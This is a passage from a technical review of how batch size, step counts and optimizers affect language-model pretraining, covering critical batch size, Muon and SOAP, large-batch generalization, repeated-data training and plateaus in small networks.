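In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Cerebras reached similar conclusions with a different design. They trained hundreds of models with AdamW and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. With this schedule, the loss partway through a run is a poor guide to the final loss of a run planned to end at that point. They therefore trained models at each batch size for several lengths, fitted a curve of final loss against tokens, and read off the number of tokens needed to reach the target loss.

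The 2018 formula fitted these results well except at very small batches. The critical batch size grew roughly as *D*^0.5 and the batch size that gave the lowest loss grew roughly as *D*^0.4. Neither depended on model size. Bergsma and colleagues used different text from Zhang and colleagues, as well as a different architecture, learning-rate schedule and weight decay, so the square-root relationship is unlikely to be specific to one training recipe.

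They also compared batch sizes at equal compute, which is the most direct test of whether total compute determines the loss. They trained a 610-million-parameter model on about 12 billion tokens with eight batch sizes, tuning weight decay for each. (Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights during training.)

| Batch (sequences) | Steps relative to the 252-sequence run | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
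| 126 | 2 | 2.565 |
| 252 | 1 | 2.563 |
| 504 | 1/2 | 2.570 |
| 1,008 | 1/4 | 2.592 |
| 2,016 | 1/8 | 2.637 |
| 8,064 | 1/32 | 2.891 |

Total compute does not determine the loss. But a fourfold difference in steps, between the top and third rows, changes the loss by less than 0.01. The loss rises substantially only when the number of steps falls much further. Poor tuning makes this increase somewhat larger. With the default weight decay, the loss at the largest batch was 2.923.

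Which model trains fastest also depends on how developers spread the work over chips. Bergsma and colleagues first assumed that step time grows in proportion to model size, as it did on their hardware. Under that assumption, small models trained on a lot of text can be the best choice for a quick run, because their steps are short and the extra data allows larger batches. In their large-batch runs, a 266-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter needed less time and less compute than a 610-million-parameter model trained on 20. They then considered an extreme case in which developers spread each step over so many chips that its length no longer depends on model size. In that case, large models trained on little text finish first but use more compute.

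### How the critical batch size changes during a run

A single critical batch size describes a whole run on average. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI measured it at different points within a run. They continued training from saved checkpoints of the open OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using several batch sizes from each checkpoint. After 2 billion more tokens, they looked for the largest batch size whose loss was within 0.01 of the loss from every smaller one.

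The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. Both models followed a similar pattern. The gradient noise scale, which McCandlish and colleagues proposed as a way to estimate critical batch size with little compute, was several orders of magnitude lower, and for the 7-billion-parameter model it did not follow the same trend. The theory behind that estimate assumes plain gradient descent and equal curvature in every direction, and neither assumption holds for a language model trained with Adam.

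The plateau is hard to reconcile with a critical batch that keeps growing as the square root of the data. If the critical batch never exceeded 17 million tokens, every additional trillion tokens of data would require about 60,000 more steps, and steps would eventually grow in proportion to data. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear whether their measurements would produce the square-root law when averaged over a run. Their test also used only 2 billion tokens, which is about 120 steps at a batch of 17 million tokens, so some larger batches might have caught up later. The tolerance of 0.01 was arbitrary.

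These results support McCandlish and colleagues' idea of enlarging the batch during a run. Merrill and colleagues tested it by training the 1-billion-parameter model three times, each time on 608 billion tokens and then on a final 50 billion while the learning rate fell to zero. One run began with batches of 4.2 million tokens and doubled them after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. The other two kept the batch size fixed. Merrill and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to a set of question-answering tests, in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

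| Batch (tokens) | Total steps | Loss before final phase | Loss after final phase | Answer score before | Answer score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 million | 157,000 | 2.606 | 2.549 | 1.011 | 1.000 |
| 4.2 rising to 16.8 million | 89,000 | 2.589 | 2.543 | 1.032 | 1.008 |
| 16.8 million | 39,000 | 2.596 | 2.551 | 1.057 | 1.019 |

The run with a growing batch reached the lowest loss with 43% fewer steps than the small-batch run, but its answer score was worse. Across the runs, those with more steps always had better answer scores. This hints that steps might affect abilities in ways that training loss does not capture, but the evidence is weak because each row is a single run and the larger batches also came with higher learning rates. Merrill and colleagues regard the downstream results as broadly comparable and warn that such small differences are difficult to measure.

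### The constant-rate phase of modern schedules

Many developers now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the learning rate constant for most of a run and lowers it only at the end. Zhou and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the 2018 formula fails during the constant phase, when small batches eventually need more tokens than larger ones.

In the replacement formula, the number of tokens eventually rises linearly with the number of steps, and the slope is the smallest batch size that can reach the target loss. Both this batch size and the most data-efficient one grow as the target loss falls. The earlier formula fails only for small batches, so training with large batches still requires a minimum number of steps.

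The end of the learning-rate schedule probably explains much of the disagreement with earlier results. Bergsma and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero and found that the 2018 formula worked except at the smallest batches. Zhang and colleagues kept the rate constant but averaged the weights, and the formula also fitted their data well. Both techniques remove noise, which limits how well small batches train at a constant rate. Zhou and colleagues measured the loss without either technique and fitted their curve at only one learning rate. A developer who compared two batch sizes halfway through a run could therefore pick a larger batch than the finished model would need.

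Zhou and colleagues also tried growing batches on two larger models. They began with batches of 2 million tokens and increased them to 4, 5 and then 6 million, changing every 125 billion tokens. This gave lower loss and better scores on knowledge tests than a fixed batch of 4 million. But the growing schedule takes more steps, about 140,000 over 500 billion tokens compared with 125,000 for the fixed batch. Raising the learning rate along with the batch, as Merrill and colleagues had done, brought no further benefit. With weaker weight decay, the advantage of the growing schedule almost disappeared.

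### A loss formula with a term for steps

Most of these experiments fix a target loss and ask how many steps it takes. Schaipp instead predicted the final loss from model size, batch size and steps, using two large collections of AdamW runs. For each combination, Schaipp kept only the run with the best learning rate. The first collection comes from Li and colleagues, who used it in 2025 to derive a rule for batch size known as the Step Law. Schaipp fitted the three-term law to 246 of these runs, with models of 59 million to 1.07 billion parameters:

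*L* = 0.00 + 12.6/*N*^0.132 + 4.9/*B*^0.139 + 4.27/*S*^0.182.

The other collection comes from the OpenEuroLLM project. A fit to 191 of its runs gives

*L* = 0.264 + 180/*N*^0.292 + 2.62/*B*^0.0705 + 2.73/*S*^0.156.

The terms after the floor are penalties for limited model size, batch size and steps. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 10,000 steps, the first fit gives:

| Batch (tokens) | Training tokens | Size penalty | Batch penalty | Step penalty | Loss |
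|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 billion | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 2.33 |
| 10 million | 100 billion | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 2.14 |
| 100 million | 1 trillion | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 1.99 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 0.82 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.62 |

The step penalty stays at 0.80 however much compute goes into each step. With 100,000 steps it would be 0.53, and with a million steps 0.35.

The formula also gives the extra data needed to replace steps with larger batches. The same model would reach a loss of 2.06 after 100,000 steps with batches of 1 million tokens. Reaching that loss in 10,000 steps would take batches of about 32 million tokens and 3.2 times as much data, and reaching it in 3,000 steps would take batches of 2 billion tokens and about 60 times as much data. No batch size would be large enough to reach it in fewer than roughly 900 steps.

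These figures illustrate the formula and are not reliable forecasts. The largest batch in the first collection had 4.2 million tokens, so most of the table lies outside the tested range. The near-zero floor is also implausible, because text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. When Schaipp changed the fitting procedure to discourage very small floors, the estimated floor rose to 0.73, but the best batch size hardly changed. The two fits also give very different estimates of the effect of model size.

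Schaipp also reports that the formula is off by about 0.016 on average for the runs used in the first fit, and does worse for very small and very large amounts of data. It predicts that loss falls much more slowly with extra data than a conventional scaling law fitted to the same collection predicts. Schaipp therefore advises against using it to divide compute between model size and data, and uses a separate fit to estimate how much a poorly chosen batch size harms training. The formula is best at finding the batch size with the lowest loss, and its results for that agree closely with the Step Law.

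### Extrapolating to 100 trillion tokens

The Step Law gives the best batch size, in tokens, as

*B* = 0.58 × *D*^0.571.

For 1 trillion tokens, this gives a batch of about 4.1 million tokens and a run of about 240,000 steps. For 100 trillion tokens, the batch grows to about 57 million and the run to about 1.75 million steps. The number of steps is the data divided by the batch size, which makes it proportional to *D*^0.429, so training on 100 times the data takes about seven times the steps. If each step took the same time, the run would last about seven times as long, however many chips the developer had. Forecasts of a latency wall are based on this kind of growth in steps.

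This is a long extrapolation. A batch of 57 million tokens is almost 14 times larger than the largest one in Schaipp's version of the Step Law data. Other published rules give different answers:

| Rule | Batch in tokens | Steps for 1 trillion tokens | Steps for 100 trillion tokens | Growth in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step Law | 0.58 × *D*^0.571 | 242,000 | 1.75 million | 7.2 times |
| Schaipp, first fit | 0.667 × *D*^0.566 | 242,000 | 1.79 million | 7.4 times |
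| DeepSeek | 0.086 × *D*^0.688 | 64,000 | 271,000 | 4.2 times |
| Zhang and colleagues, 20% definition | 17.75 × *D*^0.47 | 129,000 | 1.48 million | 11.5 times |

Zhang and colleagues' rule gives the largest batch size that is still reasonably efficient, while the other three estimate the best batch size. Bergsma and colleagues' exponents imply 17 times as many steps at the best batch size and 10 times as many at the critical batch size. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent implies an increase of only about 30%, if model size grows in proportion to data. All the newer measurements therefore imply much faster growth in steps than the 2020 forecast, although they differ from one another by a factor of about four.

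Some of this disagreement arises because the exponents are sensitive to the choice of runs. Schaipp refitted the Step Law directly to the best batch size for each amount of data. Using all the runs gave an exponent of 0.584, but leaving out the run groups with the most data for each model size lowered it to 0.468. With the lower exponent, a hundredfold increase in data is predicted to multiply the number of steps by almost 12 instead of about 7. The three-term law was more stable because it also uses information from runs with poorly chosen batch sizes. With only two batch sizes for each combination of model and data, it still gave an exponent of 0.555.

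### How much better optimizers help

Every rule in the table comes from runs with Adam or similar optimizers. The theory predicts that optimizers that correct for curvature can make good use of larger batches, and recent experiments tested this with SOAP and Muon, which both work on whole weight matrices. SOAP rotates the gradient into directions estimated from past gradients, applies an Adam-style update there and rotates the result back. Muon adjusts each update to have roughly equal strength in all the matrix's main directions.

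The largest test comes from Nvidia. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) started from a batch of 25 million tokens and increased it up to fourfold. Most of its models were mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. This design makes large batches easier to use because only the shared parts of the network process the whole batch. If each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, an average expert processes only about 3% of the batch.

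One of these models had 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion were active for each token, and trained on 3 trillion tokens. With AdamW and a batch of 25 million, this takes about 119,000 steps. With Muon and a batch of 75 million, it takes about 40,000, plus some extra because the batch started small and grew. The Muon model nevertheless did about as well or better on most tests:

| Test | AdamW, 25 million | Muon, 25 million | Muon, 50 million | Muon, 75 million |
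|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 54.5 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 55.6 |
| Coding average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 |

Muon therefore allowed roughly a threefold cut in steps without an obvious loss of ability compared with AdamW. Muon's MMLU-Pro score falls with each increase in batch size, and its mathematics average is also highest at the smallest batch, so these scores do not support Khona and colleagues' statement that Muon keeps improving as the batch grows. In a second comparison, on a 72-billion-parameter model, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW with twice the batch size, and scored higher on coding but lower on mathematics.

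The experiment does not show how far Muon raises the critical batch size, because Khona and colleagues compared only a few multiples of one batch size and did not fit the trade-off between steps and tokens. They also set learning rates by matching typical update size across optimizers instead of tuning each optimizer separately. Their large-batch runs on these two models began with smaller batches, while the AdamW baselines did not, so part of Muon's advantage could come from the gradual increase in batch size.

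Smaller studies found an effect in the same direction. In *Muon* (2025), which combined the optimizer with mixture-of-experts models, Muon reached a given loss with 48% to 52% of the compute that AdamW needed, or about half as many steps at the same batch size and model size. AdamW also needed more tokens relative to Muon as batch size increased. In *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025), Muon's critical batch size on a 320-million-parameter language model was comparable to AdamW's or larger, and the gap in final loss between the two optimizers widened as batches grew.

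A more precise figure would require agreement on how to measure the difference. Researchers often plot steps against batch size and take the point where the curve bends as the critical batch size. Essential AI's *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) warns that this can mislead. On logarithmic axes, a slope of −1 means that doubling the batch halves the steps. If the slope is already shallower than that, larger batches need more data to reach the same loss, even before any visible bend. A curve can also bend several times without reaching a critical batch size. Comparing how many tokens two optimizers need at each batch size avoids this problem but doesn't give a critical batch size for either. None of these studies tested a Gauss-Newton method, which uses a fuller estimate of curvature.

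SOAP slightly outperformed Muon in Khona and colleagues' tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, but only after they modified SOAP. The standard version saves computation by updating its estimate of the main gradient directions only about every ten steps, and each update leaves out the current gradient. With large batches, the outdated estimates caused the loss to oscillate. A 621-million-parameter model recovered, but training of an 8-billion-parameter model diverged. Khona and colleagues fixed this by updating the estimate at every step and including the current gradient. The change adds computation to each step, so training time may fall by a smaller proportion than the number of steps.

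## Experiments on whether large batches generalize worse

A large batch can harm a model in two ways. The run may take too few steps to fit the training data, which leaves the training loss higher, or the model may fit the training data just as well and still do worse on new data. Extra steps can fix the first problem. The second would be more serious, because small batches would then have a benefit that extra compute cannot provide. Experimenters can easily mistake one problem for the other, because they usually keep the number of passes over the data (epochs) the same when they enlarge the batch, which reduces the number of steps.

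Most of the early evidence comes from image classifiers trained on the same pictures many times. Developers usually train language models on each text about once, which largely removes the second problem. It returns when they repeat a limited supply of text.

### Sharp and flat minima

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues trained six small networks on image and speech tasks until the training loss stopped falling, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. With the larger batch, every network's accuracy on new data was lower, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. In the case with the largest drop, the large-batch network fitted its training images slightly better (99.6% against 99.1%) but classified only 57.8% of new images correctly, against 63.1% for the small-batch network. Keskar and colleagues called this drop the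 "generalization gap", a term that more often means the difference between one model's results on training data and on new data.

They explained it by the shape of the loss around the final weights. The weights that suit the training data best are slightly wrong for new data. In a flat valley this error costs little, while in a narrow one the loss rises steeply. Keskar and colleagues argued that the noise in small-batch gradients knocks the weights out of narrow valleys. To measure sharpness, they searched a tiny box around the final weights for the highest loss and calculated

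100 × (highest loss − final loss) / (1 + final loss).

On one image task the result was about 9 for small batches and 925 for large ones.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues objected that sharpness depends on how the weights are scaled. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs unchanged. Multiplying the weights entering such a unit by 10 and dividing the weights leaving it by 10 does not change the network's outputs, but it makes the loss 100 times more curved in the outgoing weights. Sharpness of this kind therefore cannot by itself determine how a model does on new data, although Keskar and colleagues' correlation still needs an explanation. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested measures that this rescaling does not affect. In several cases, sharper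 models did better on data unlike the training set.

### More steps, or better learning rates

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, attributed the worse generalization of large-batch training to too few updates. They found that the distance between the weights and their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of steps, so reaching a distant flat minimum would take very many steps. A large-batch run takes fewer steps per epoch, so with the usual number of epochs it would stop too soon.

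Hoffer and colleagues compared batch sizes on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images. One network scored 92.8% with batches of 128 and 86.1% with batches of 4,096. A higher learning rate raised the large-batch score to 89.3%. Batch normalization rescales a network's signals using averages over the batch, and computing those averages over groups of 128 images instead raised the score to 90.5%. Finally, they trained the large-batch network for as many steps as the small-batch one, and it reached 93.1%. With all these changes, five of their six small networks matched or beat their small-batch scores, and the sixth came within 0.2 points. But taking the same number of steps with batches 32 times larger requires 32 times as much compute, and it saves no time because the steps still run one after another.

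In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on ImageNet, which has over a million images, using batches of up to 8,192 images with no loss of accuracy. At the largest batch size, training took 32 times fewer steps than at their usual batch size of 256, and it finished in one hour on 256 GPUs instead of 29 hours on eight.

Goyal and colleagues' main rule was to multiply the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. Suppose a run takes *k* small steps with learning rate *η*. If the gradient barely changes during those steps, one step with a batch *k* times larger and a learning rate of *kη* moves the weights about as far in the same direction. The gradient changes quickly at the start of training, so they raised the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs. The training curves for small and large batches then nearly coincided,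 which suggests that poor optimization caused the earlier trouble on ImageNet. Accuracy fell quickly when the batch size exceeded about 8,000 images. Akiba and Suzuki (2017), in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, soon reached comparable accuracy with batches of about 32,000 images by using a different warm-up method, so part of that limit also came from the training recipe.

Dataset size may explain much of the difference between these results. A batch of 4,096 is 8% of CIFAR-10, while 8,192 is less than 1% of ImageNet.

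### Equal steps and lower training loss

None of these experiments ruled out a harmful effect at much larger batches. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Elsen and De, 2020) looked for such an effect by training on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 steps at every batch size and searching for the best learning rate for each.

| Batch (images) | Final training loss | Accuracy on new images |
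|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.232 | 93.5% |
| 1,024 | 0.107 | 94.5% |
| 2,048 | 0.058 | 94.9% |
| 8,192 | 0.017 | 94.6% |
| 16,384 | 0.019 | 92.5% |
| 32,768 | 0.039 | 89.9% |

Models trained with the two largest batches fitted the training images better than those trained with a batch of 2,048 but did clearly worse on new images, so too few steps cannot be the reason. Hoffer and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because their batch of 4,096 is in the range where Smith and colleagues found little harm.

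Smith and colleagues explain the drop with a "temperature", the learning rate divided by the batch size, which sets how strongly noise perturbs the weights. A developer can keep the temperature constant by raising the learning rate along with the batch size, but only until the curvature of the loss makes training unstable. Beyond that point, a larger batch means less noise. As evidence, they found that training for 128 times as many epochs only halved the learning rate that worked best on new data, while the rate that was best for training loss fell 16-fold.

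Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, then showed that something else could do the work of the noise. They put all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images into every batch and improved the recipe in stages:

| Training method | Epochs | Steps | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.7% |
| Full batch | 300 | 300 | 75.4% |
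| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.4% |
| The same with a limit on update size | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.9% |
| The same with a gradient penalty and higher learning rate | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.7% |

The gradient penalty comes from earlier mathematical work, which found that small-batch training behaves roughly as if it minimized the squared length of each batch's gradient as well as the loss. Geiping and colleagues added that squared length to the loss directly. Adding it to the small-batch run made almost no difference, which suggests that small-batch training already had the penalty's benefit.

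Adding random noise to the full-batch gradient worked badly, with scores of 61% and 79%. *Improved generalization by noise enhancement* (Mori and Ueda, 2020) had more success with a method designed to strengthen the noise that training already produces, and its large-batch runs did better than small-batch ones. The form of the noise therefore probably matters.

Geiping and colleagues used 39 times fewer steps than the small-batch run, but they made ten times as many passes over the data and also had to compute the penalty. Chips can calculate the penalty for different parts of the data in parallel. On this small task, parallel computation replaced most of the sequential steps without harming the model, but it required much more total compute.

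### Training on fresh data

When a model sees each example only once, every batch is a new sample of the data the developer wants it to handle. The model cannot lower its loss by memorizing examples, because none of them repeat, so training loss is nearly the same as loss on new data. Batch size could still matter if gradient noise led training towards a different kind of solution.

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, tested whether large batches generalize worse on two image tasks and a small language model. With repeated data, small batches eventually generalized better. With fresh data, larger batches were always better after the same number of steps. They also trained a model with small batches and then switched it to large ones. Its loss dropped sharply, then followed the loss curve of a model trained with large batches from the start, shifted in time. They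 concluded that noisy, small-batch training follows roughly the same "golden path" as noiseless training, with some delay.

The models' outputs also became similar after the switch, which fits the hypothesis that steps and compute matter only through loss. Weight decay, a standard defence against overfitting, still improved some of the single-pass runs, so the result is not true by definition. The models could still differ in some rare ability even though their outputs are similar on average.

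Small batches remain attractive for single-pass training because they can use data efficiently. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens, using batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences, each 512 tokens long. After careful tuning, all four optimizers did best with the smallest batches. Gradient descent without momentum was competitive with the smallest batches but fell behind as batches grew.

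Marek and colleagues traced some earlier failures of small batches to an Adam setting called *β*₂, which controls how quickly old gradients lose weight in the running average that scales the updates. At the common value of 0.95, a gradient loses half its weight after about 14 steps, which is about 7,000 sequences with batches of 512 but only 14 with batches of one. They instead kept this half-life constant in tokens, which raises *β*₂ to 0.9999 for a batch of one. When they repeated an earlier experiment with this rule, the disadvantage of small batches disappeared. The same setting may explain some of the evidence that very small batches waste data. Other optimizers may not have such a simple rule. Dang and colleagues found none for Muon that worked consistently across training settings.

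At 1.3 billion parameters, Adam with a batch of one did better than a standard recipe with a batch of 512, but Marek and colleagues lacked the resources to tune the standard recipe. When they tuned both on a 124-million-parameter model, the two performed equally well. It is safer to conclude that small batches can match large ones for the same compute, but they need far more steps. The 30-million-parameter model needed about 1.2 million steps with a batch of one and only about 290 with the largest batch. Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that fully uses the hardware, which on a large cluster can still be many millions of tokens.

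### Repeating a limited supply of text

Whether single-pass results will keep applying depends on how much new text developers can find. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, studied the opposite case, in which compute is plentiful and the text is fixed. Min trained models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters on a pool of 1 billion tokens. For each batch size, Min tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs, then measured the validation loss, which is the loss on text kept out of training. Sequences were 4,096 tokens long. The largest model gave these results:

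| Batch (sequences) | Batch (tokens) | Best number of epochs | Steps | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 66,000 | 20 | 305,000 | 3.017 |
| 32 | 131,000 | 20 | 153,000 | 3.001 |
| 64 | 262,000 | 20 | 76,000 | 2.977 |
| 128 | 524,000 | 16 | 31,000 | 2.998 |
| 256 | 1.05 million | 12 | 11,000 | 3.037 |
| 512 | 2.1 million | 8 | 3,800 | 3.124 |

A batch of 64 was also best for the two smaller models, and for the 1.5-billion-parameter model when Min trained it on two other random pools. The loss varied far less between pools than between batch sizes. Two published rules for single-pass training suggest batches about three and five times larger for the same compute.

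The runs in the first three rows used the same compute, but their losses differ by up to 0.04, and the run with the most steps had the highest loss. With repeated data, neither compute nor the number of steps is enough to predict the loss.

The batch of 512 first had too few steps and later generalized worse, which are the two problems that large batches can cause. After one epoch its validation loss was 4.00, against 3.40 for the batch of 64, because it had taken an eighth as many steps. Later its training loss fell below that of the batch of 64, so it no longer lacked steps, but its validation loss stayed higher and began to rise after eight epochs. Min attributes this to weaker gradient noise, as Smith and colleagues had done for images. The batch of 16 also reached a lower training loss than the batch of 64 but a higher validation loss, which Min attributes to the extra steps leading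 the model to overfit the repeated text.

The explanation for the large batches is plausible, but Min did not test it directly. When Min added artificial noise to large-batch updates, the gradients spiked repeatedly and training became unstable. Tuning may also account for part of the pattern, because Min used the same Adam memory settings for every batch size. Marek and colleagues' results suggest that keeping these settings fixed handicaps small batches. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, also found that the best combination of these settings depends on batch size, with a change near the critical batch size. But poor optimization would not explain why the batches of 16 and 512 both reached lower training losses than the batch of 64.

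Other ways of preventing overfitting reduced the need for small batches. Min cut the documents into new sequences for every epoch, used the same weights to embed tokens and to predict them, and applied weight decay to those weights. The best loss fell from 2.977 to 2.946 with a batch size of 64 and from 3.124 to 3.030 with a batch size of 512, which shrank the difference between the two by more than 40%. For the two smaller models, the best batch size rose from 64 to 128.

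Min also tried DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips each take 32 steps on their own before combining their results. After the same total number of steps, DiLoCo did not consistently lower validation loss, but it scored 1.7 to 3.1 points higher on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short descriptions. This is weak evidence that two models with similar losses can differ in ability. However, Min reported the best of four DiLoCo configurations separately for each measure, which favours DiLoCo and means that the loss and the test score may come from different models.

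### GPUs and time as separate budgets

Min then compared large batches on many GPUs with smaller batches on fewer GPUs, under a range of deadlines.

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a large batch on 64 GPUs gave the lowest loss when there was time for about 8,000 steps. With time for 32,000 steps, a smaller batch on 16 GPUs did better, because the large batch gained little from the extra time. With Min's improved recipe, a batch of 512 reached its best validation loss after 28 epochs, or about 13,000 steps, and did not improve with further training. The large batch would have kept improving if it had been trained on fresh text.

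If steps take equally long, 16 GPUs running for 32,000 steps use the same GPU time as 64 GPUs running for 8,000 steps, so the slower run produced the better model with the same compute. Min measured the deadlines in steps and did not time complete runs on each cluster.

In Min's simulations, spreading the same batch over eight times as many GPUs shortened training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model 2.7-fold.

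To illustrate the conflict between GPUs and time, Min extrapolated to a model with 70 billion parameters and a pool of 10 trillion tokens. Based on the fitted curves, the best batch size is 1,536 sequences, or 6.3 million tokens, and training would need 214 epochs to come within 0.001 of the lowest possible loss. That is 340 million steps, which would take 22.6 years on 6,144 H100 GPUs at 2.1 seconds per step.

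Min calls this an extreme extrapolation and presents the numbers as illustration only. The model is 47 times larger than any in the experiments, and the pool is 3,300 times larger. Most of the 22.6 years comes from the 214 epochs, since a single pass would take about 39 days. The last epochs also reduce the loss very little. In Min's runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, stopping at 16 epochs instead of 32 raised the loss by only 0.02. Even with half as many epochs, though, the extrapolated run would take 11 years. Min's simulated speed-up of 3.75 times, which requires eight times as many GPUs, would shorten the full run only to about six years.

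The example also shows the difference between compute and time. The whole run would need about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which a cluster of 100,000 H100s at 50% utilization could do in seven months, but only if it could run the steps in parallel.

### If fresh text runs short

A shortage of text would make total compute a worse predictor of a model's quality. Doubling the batch gives the model more to learn from when the data is fresh, but part of the extra compute goes into overfitting when the data is heavily repeated. The best use of a large compute budget may then be a longer run on fewer chips.

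This matters little for developers who repeat their text only a few times. Earlier work that Min cites found that repeated text is nearly as useful as fresh text for about four epochs, although Min's results suggest the number depends on batch size. Larger pools also favoured larger batches in Min's experiments, which covered at most 3 billion tokens. Min did not test mixture-of-experts models and expects they could change the conclusions.

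Other methods may use parallel compute better than larger batches do. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, developed further ways to limit overfitting but kept the batch size fixed. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained several models independently on the same text and combined their predictions. Together with repeating the text, stronger weight decay and larger models, this matched their baseline with about a fifth of the data in experiments on 200 million tokens. The separate models can train at the same time, so adding more of them uses more chips without making the run longer. Kim and colleagues then trained a single model, one-eighth the size of the group, to imitate the group. This kept 83% of the benefit of combining models but added sequential steps.

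## Sudden learning in small networks: theory and experiment

A model's average loss usually falls smoothly, but a single ability can be absent for most of a run and then form quickly. In some small networks that theorists have solved exactly, this delay occurs even when every step uses a perfect gradient, so noisy gradients can't be its only cause. In other cases, noise may hide the right direction until the optimizer finds it by luck, and larger batches would then shorten the delay.

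### A plateau with perfect gradients

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied deep linear networks, which only multiply the input by one weight matrix after another. A single matrix can compute anything such a network can, but the network trains differently because its layers' weights multiply each other.

Suppose the data contains several independent features, each with a strength *s* that measures how strongly some pattern in the input predicts a pattern in the output. With two weight matrices and suitable starting weights, learning one feature comes down to two numbers, *a* and *b*, whose product *u* has to grow from a small starting value *u*₀ to *s*. With learning rate *η*, each step changes them as follows:

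*a* increases by *ηb*(*s* − *ab*), and *b* increases by *ηa*(*s* − *ab*).

The change in *a* is proportional to *b*, and the reverse, so when both are tiny, neither moves much. Their product grows like money earning compound interest, by a fraction of about 2*ηs* per step. It reaches half its final value after

(1/(2*ηs*)) × ln(*s*/*u*₀ − 1) steps.

With *η* = 0.01 and *u*₀ = 0.001, a feature of strength 1 takes about 345 steps to learn, and one of strength 0.1 takes about 2,300. For the stronger feature, the rise from 10% to 90% of the final value takes about 220 steps regardless of *u*₀. Each tenfold reduction in *u*₀ adds 115 steps to the plateau before the rise, so the rise looks more sudden when *u*₀ is smaller.

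Saxe and colleagues calculated every update from the whole training set, so there was no sampling noise for a larger batch to remove, and a larger batch could not reduce the 345 steps. Doubling the learning rate roughly halves the number of steps, until the rate is high enough to make training unstable. In this network, the curvature at the solution is 2*s*, so the learning rate must stay below 1/*s* for the strongest feature. Under that limit, a feature 1,000 times weaker that starts at a thousandth of its final value takes at least about 3,500 steps to learn. As with the quadratic bowl, an optimizer that rescales the gradient could reduce this minimum.

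The starting weights also affect how many steps training takes. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers to recognize handwritten digits. As depth increased, the number of steps levelled off if the starting weights kept the features separate, but kept growing if the weights were ordinary random ones. First training the network to reproduce its input partly developed the features in advance and shortened training overall, even counting the extra steps.

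Saxe and colleagues found that a network with a mildly nonlinear operation followed similar curves on one of their tasks. They warned that this probably depends on the task, because their solutions should become inaccurate once the weights grow and the nonlinearity takes effect.

### Searching for a few relevant bits

Sparse parity is a harder task that requires a nonlinear network. The input is a list of *n* random bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones among *k* particular bits is even or odd. The network has to discover which *k* bits matter. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, compare the task to a light bulb wired to *k* of *n* switches, where flipping any of those *k* toggles the light.

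With 50 bits, of which four matter, there are 230,300 possible sets of four. About 25 random examples would almost always rule out every wrong set, but finding the right one takes a long search. A guess with three correct bits and one wrong bit predicts the label no better than chance, so the learner can't tell that it was close.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues found that ordinary training nevertheless solves small versions of the task. They tested 15 network designs on inputs of 10 to 30 bits, two to four of them relevant, using batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples. In every setting, at least a fifth of the runs with the best of four learning rates succeeded within 100,000 steps. In most designs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped abruptly.

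The networks made gradual progress rather than searching at random. Some random searches would get lucky and succeed almost immediately, but none of a million runs of one setup did. Runs with the same starting weights but different training examples finished at similar times. Barak and colleagues found that the weights on the relevant bits grew steadily during the plateau. The gradient is slightly larger for those bits, and many updates amplify the difference. The error falls only once those weights stand out from the others.

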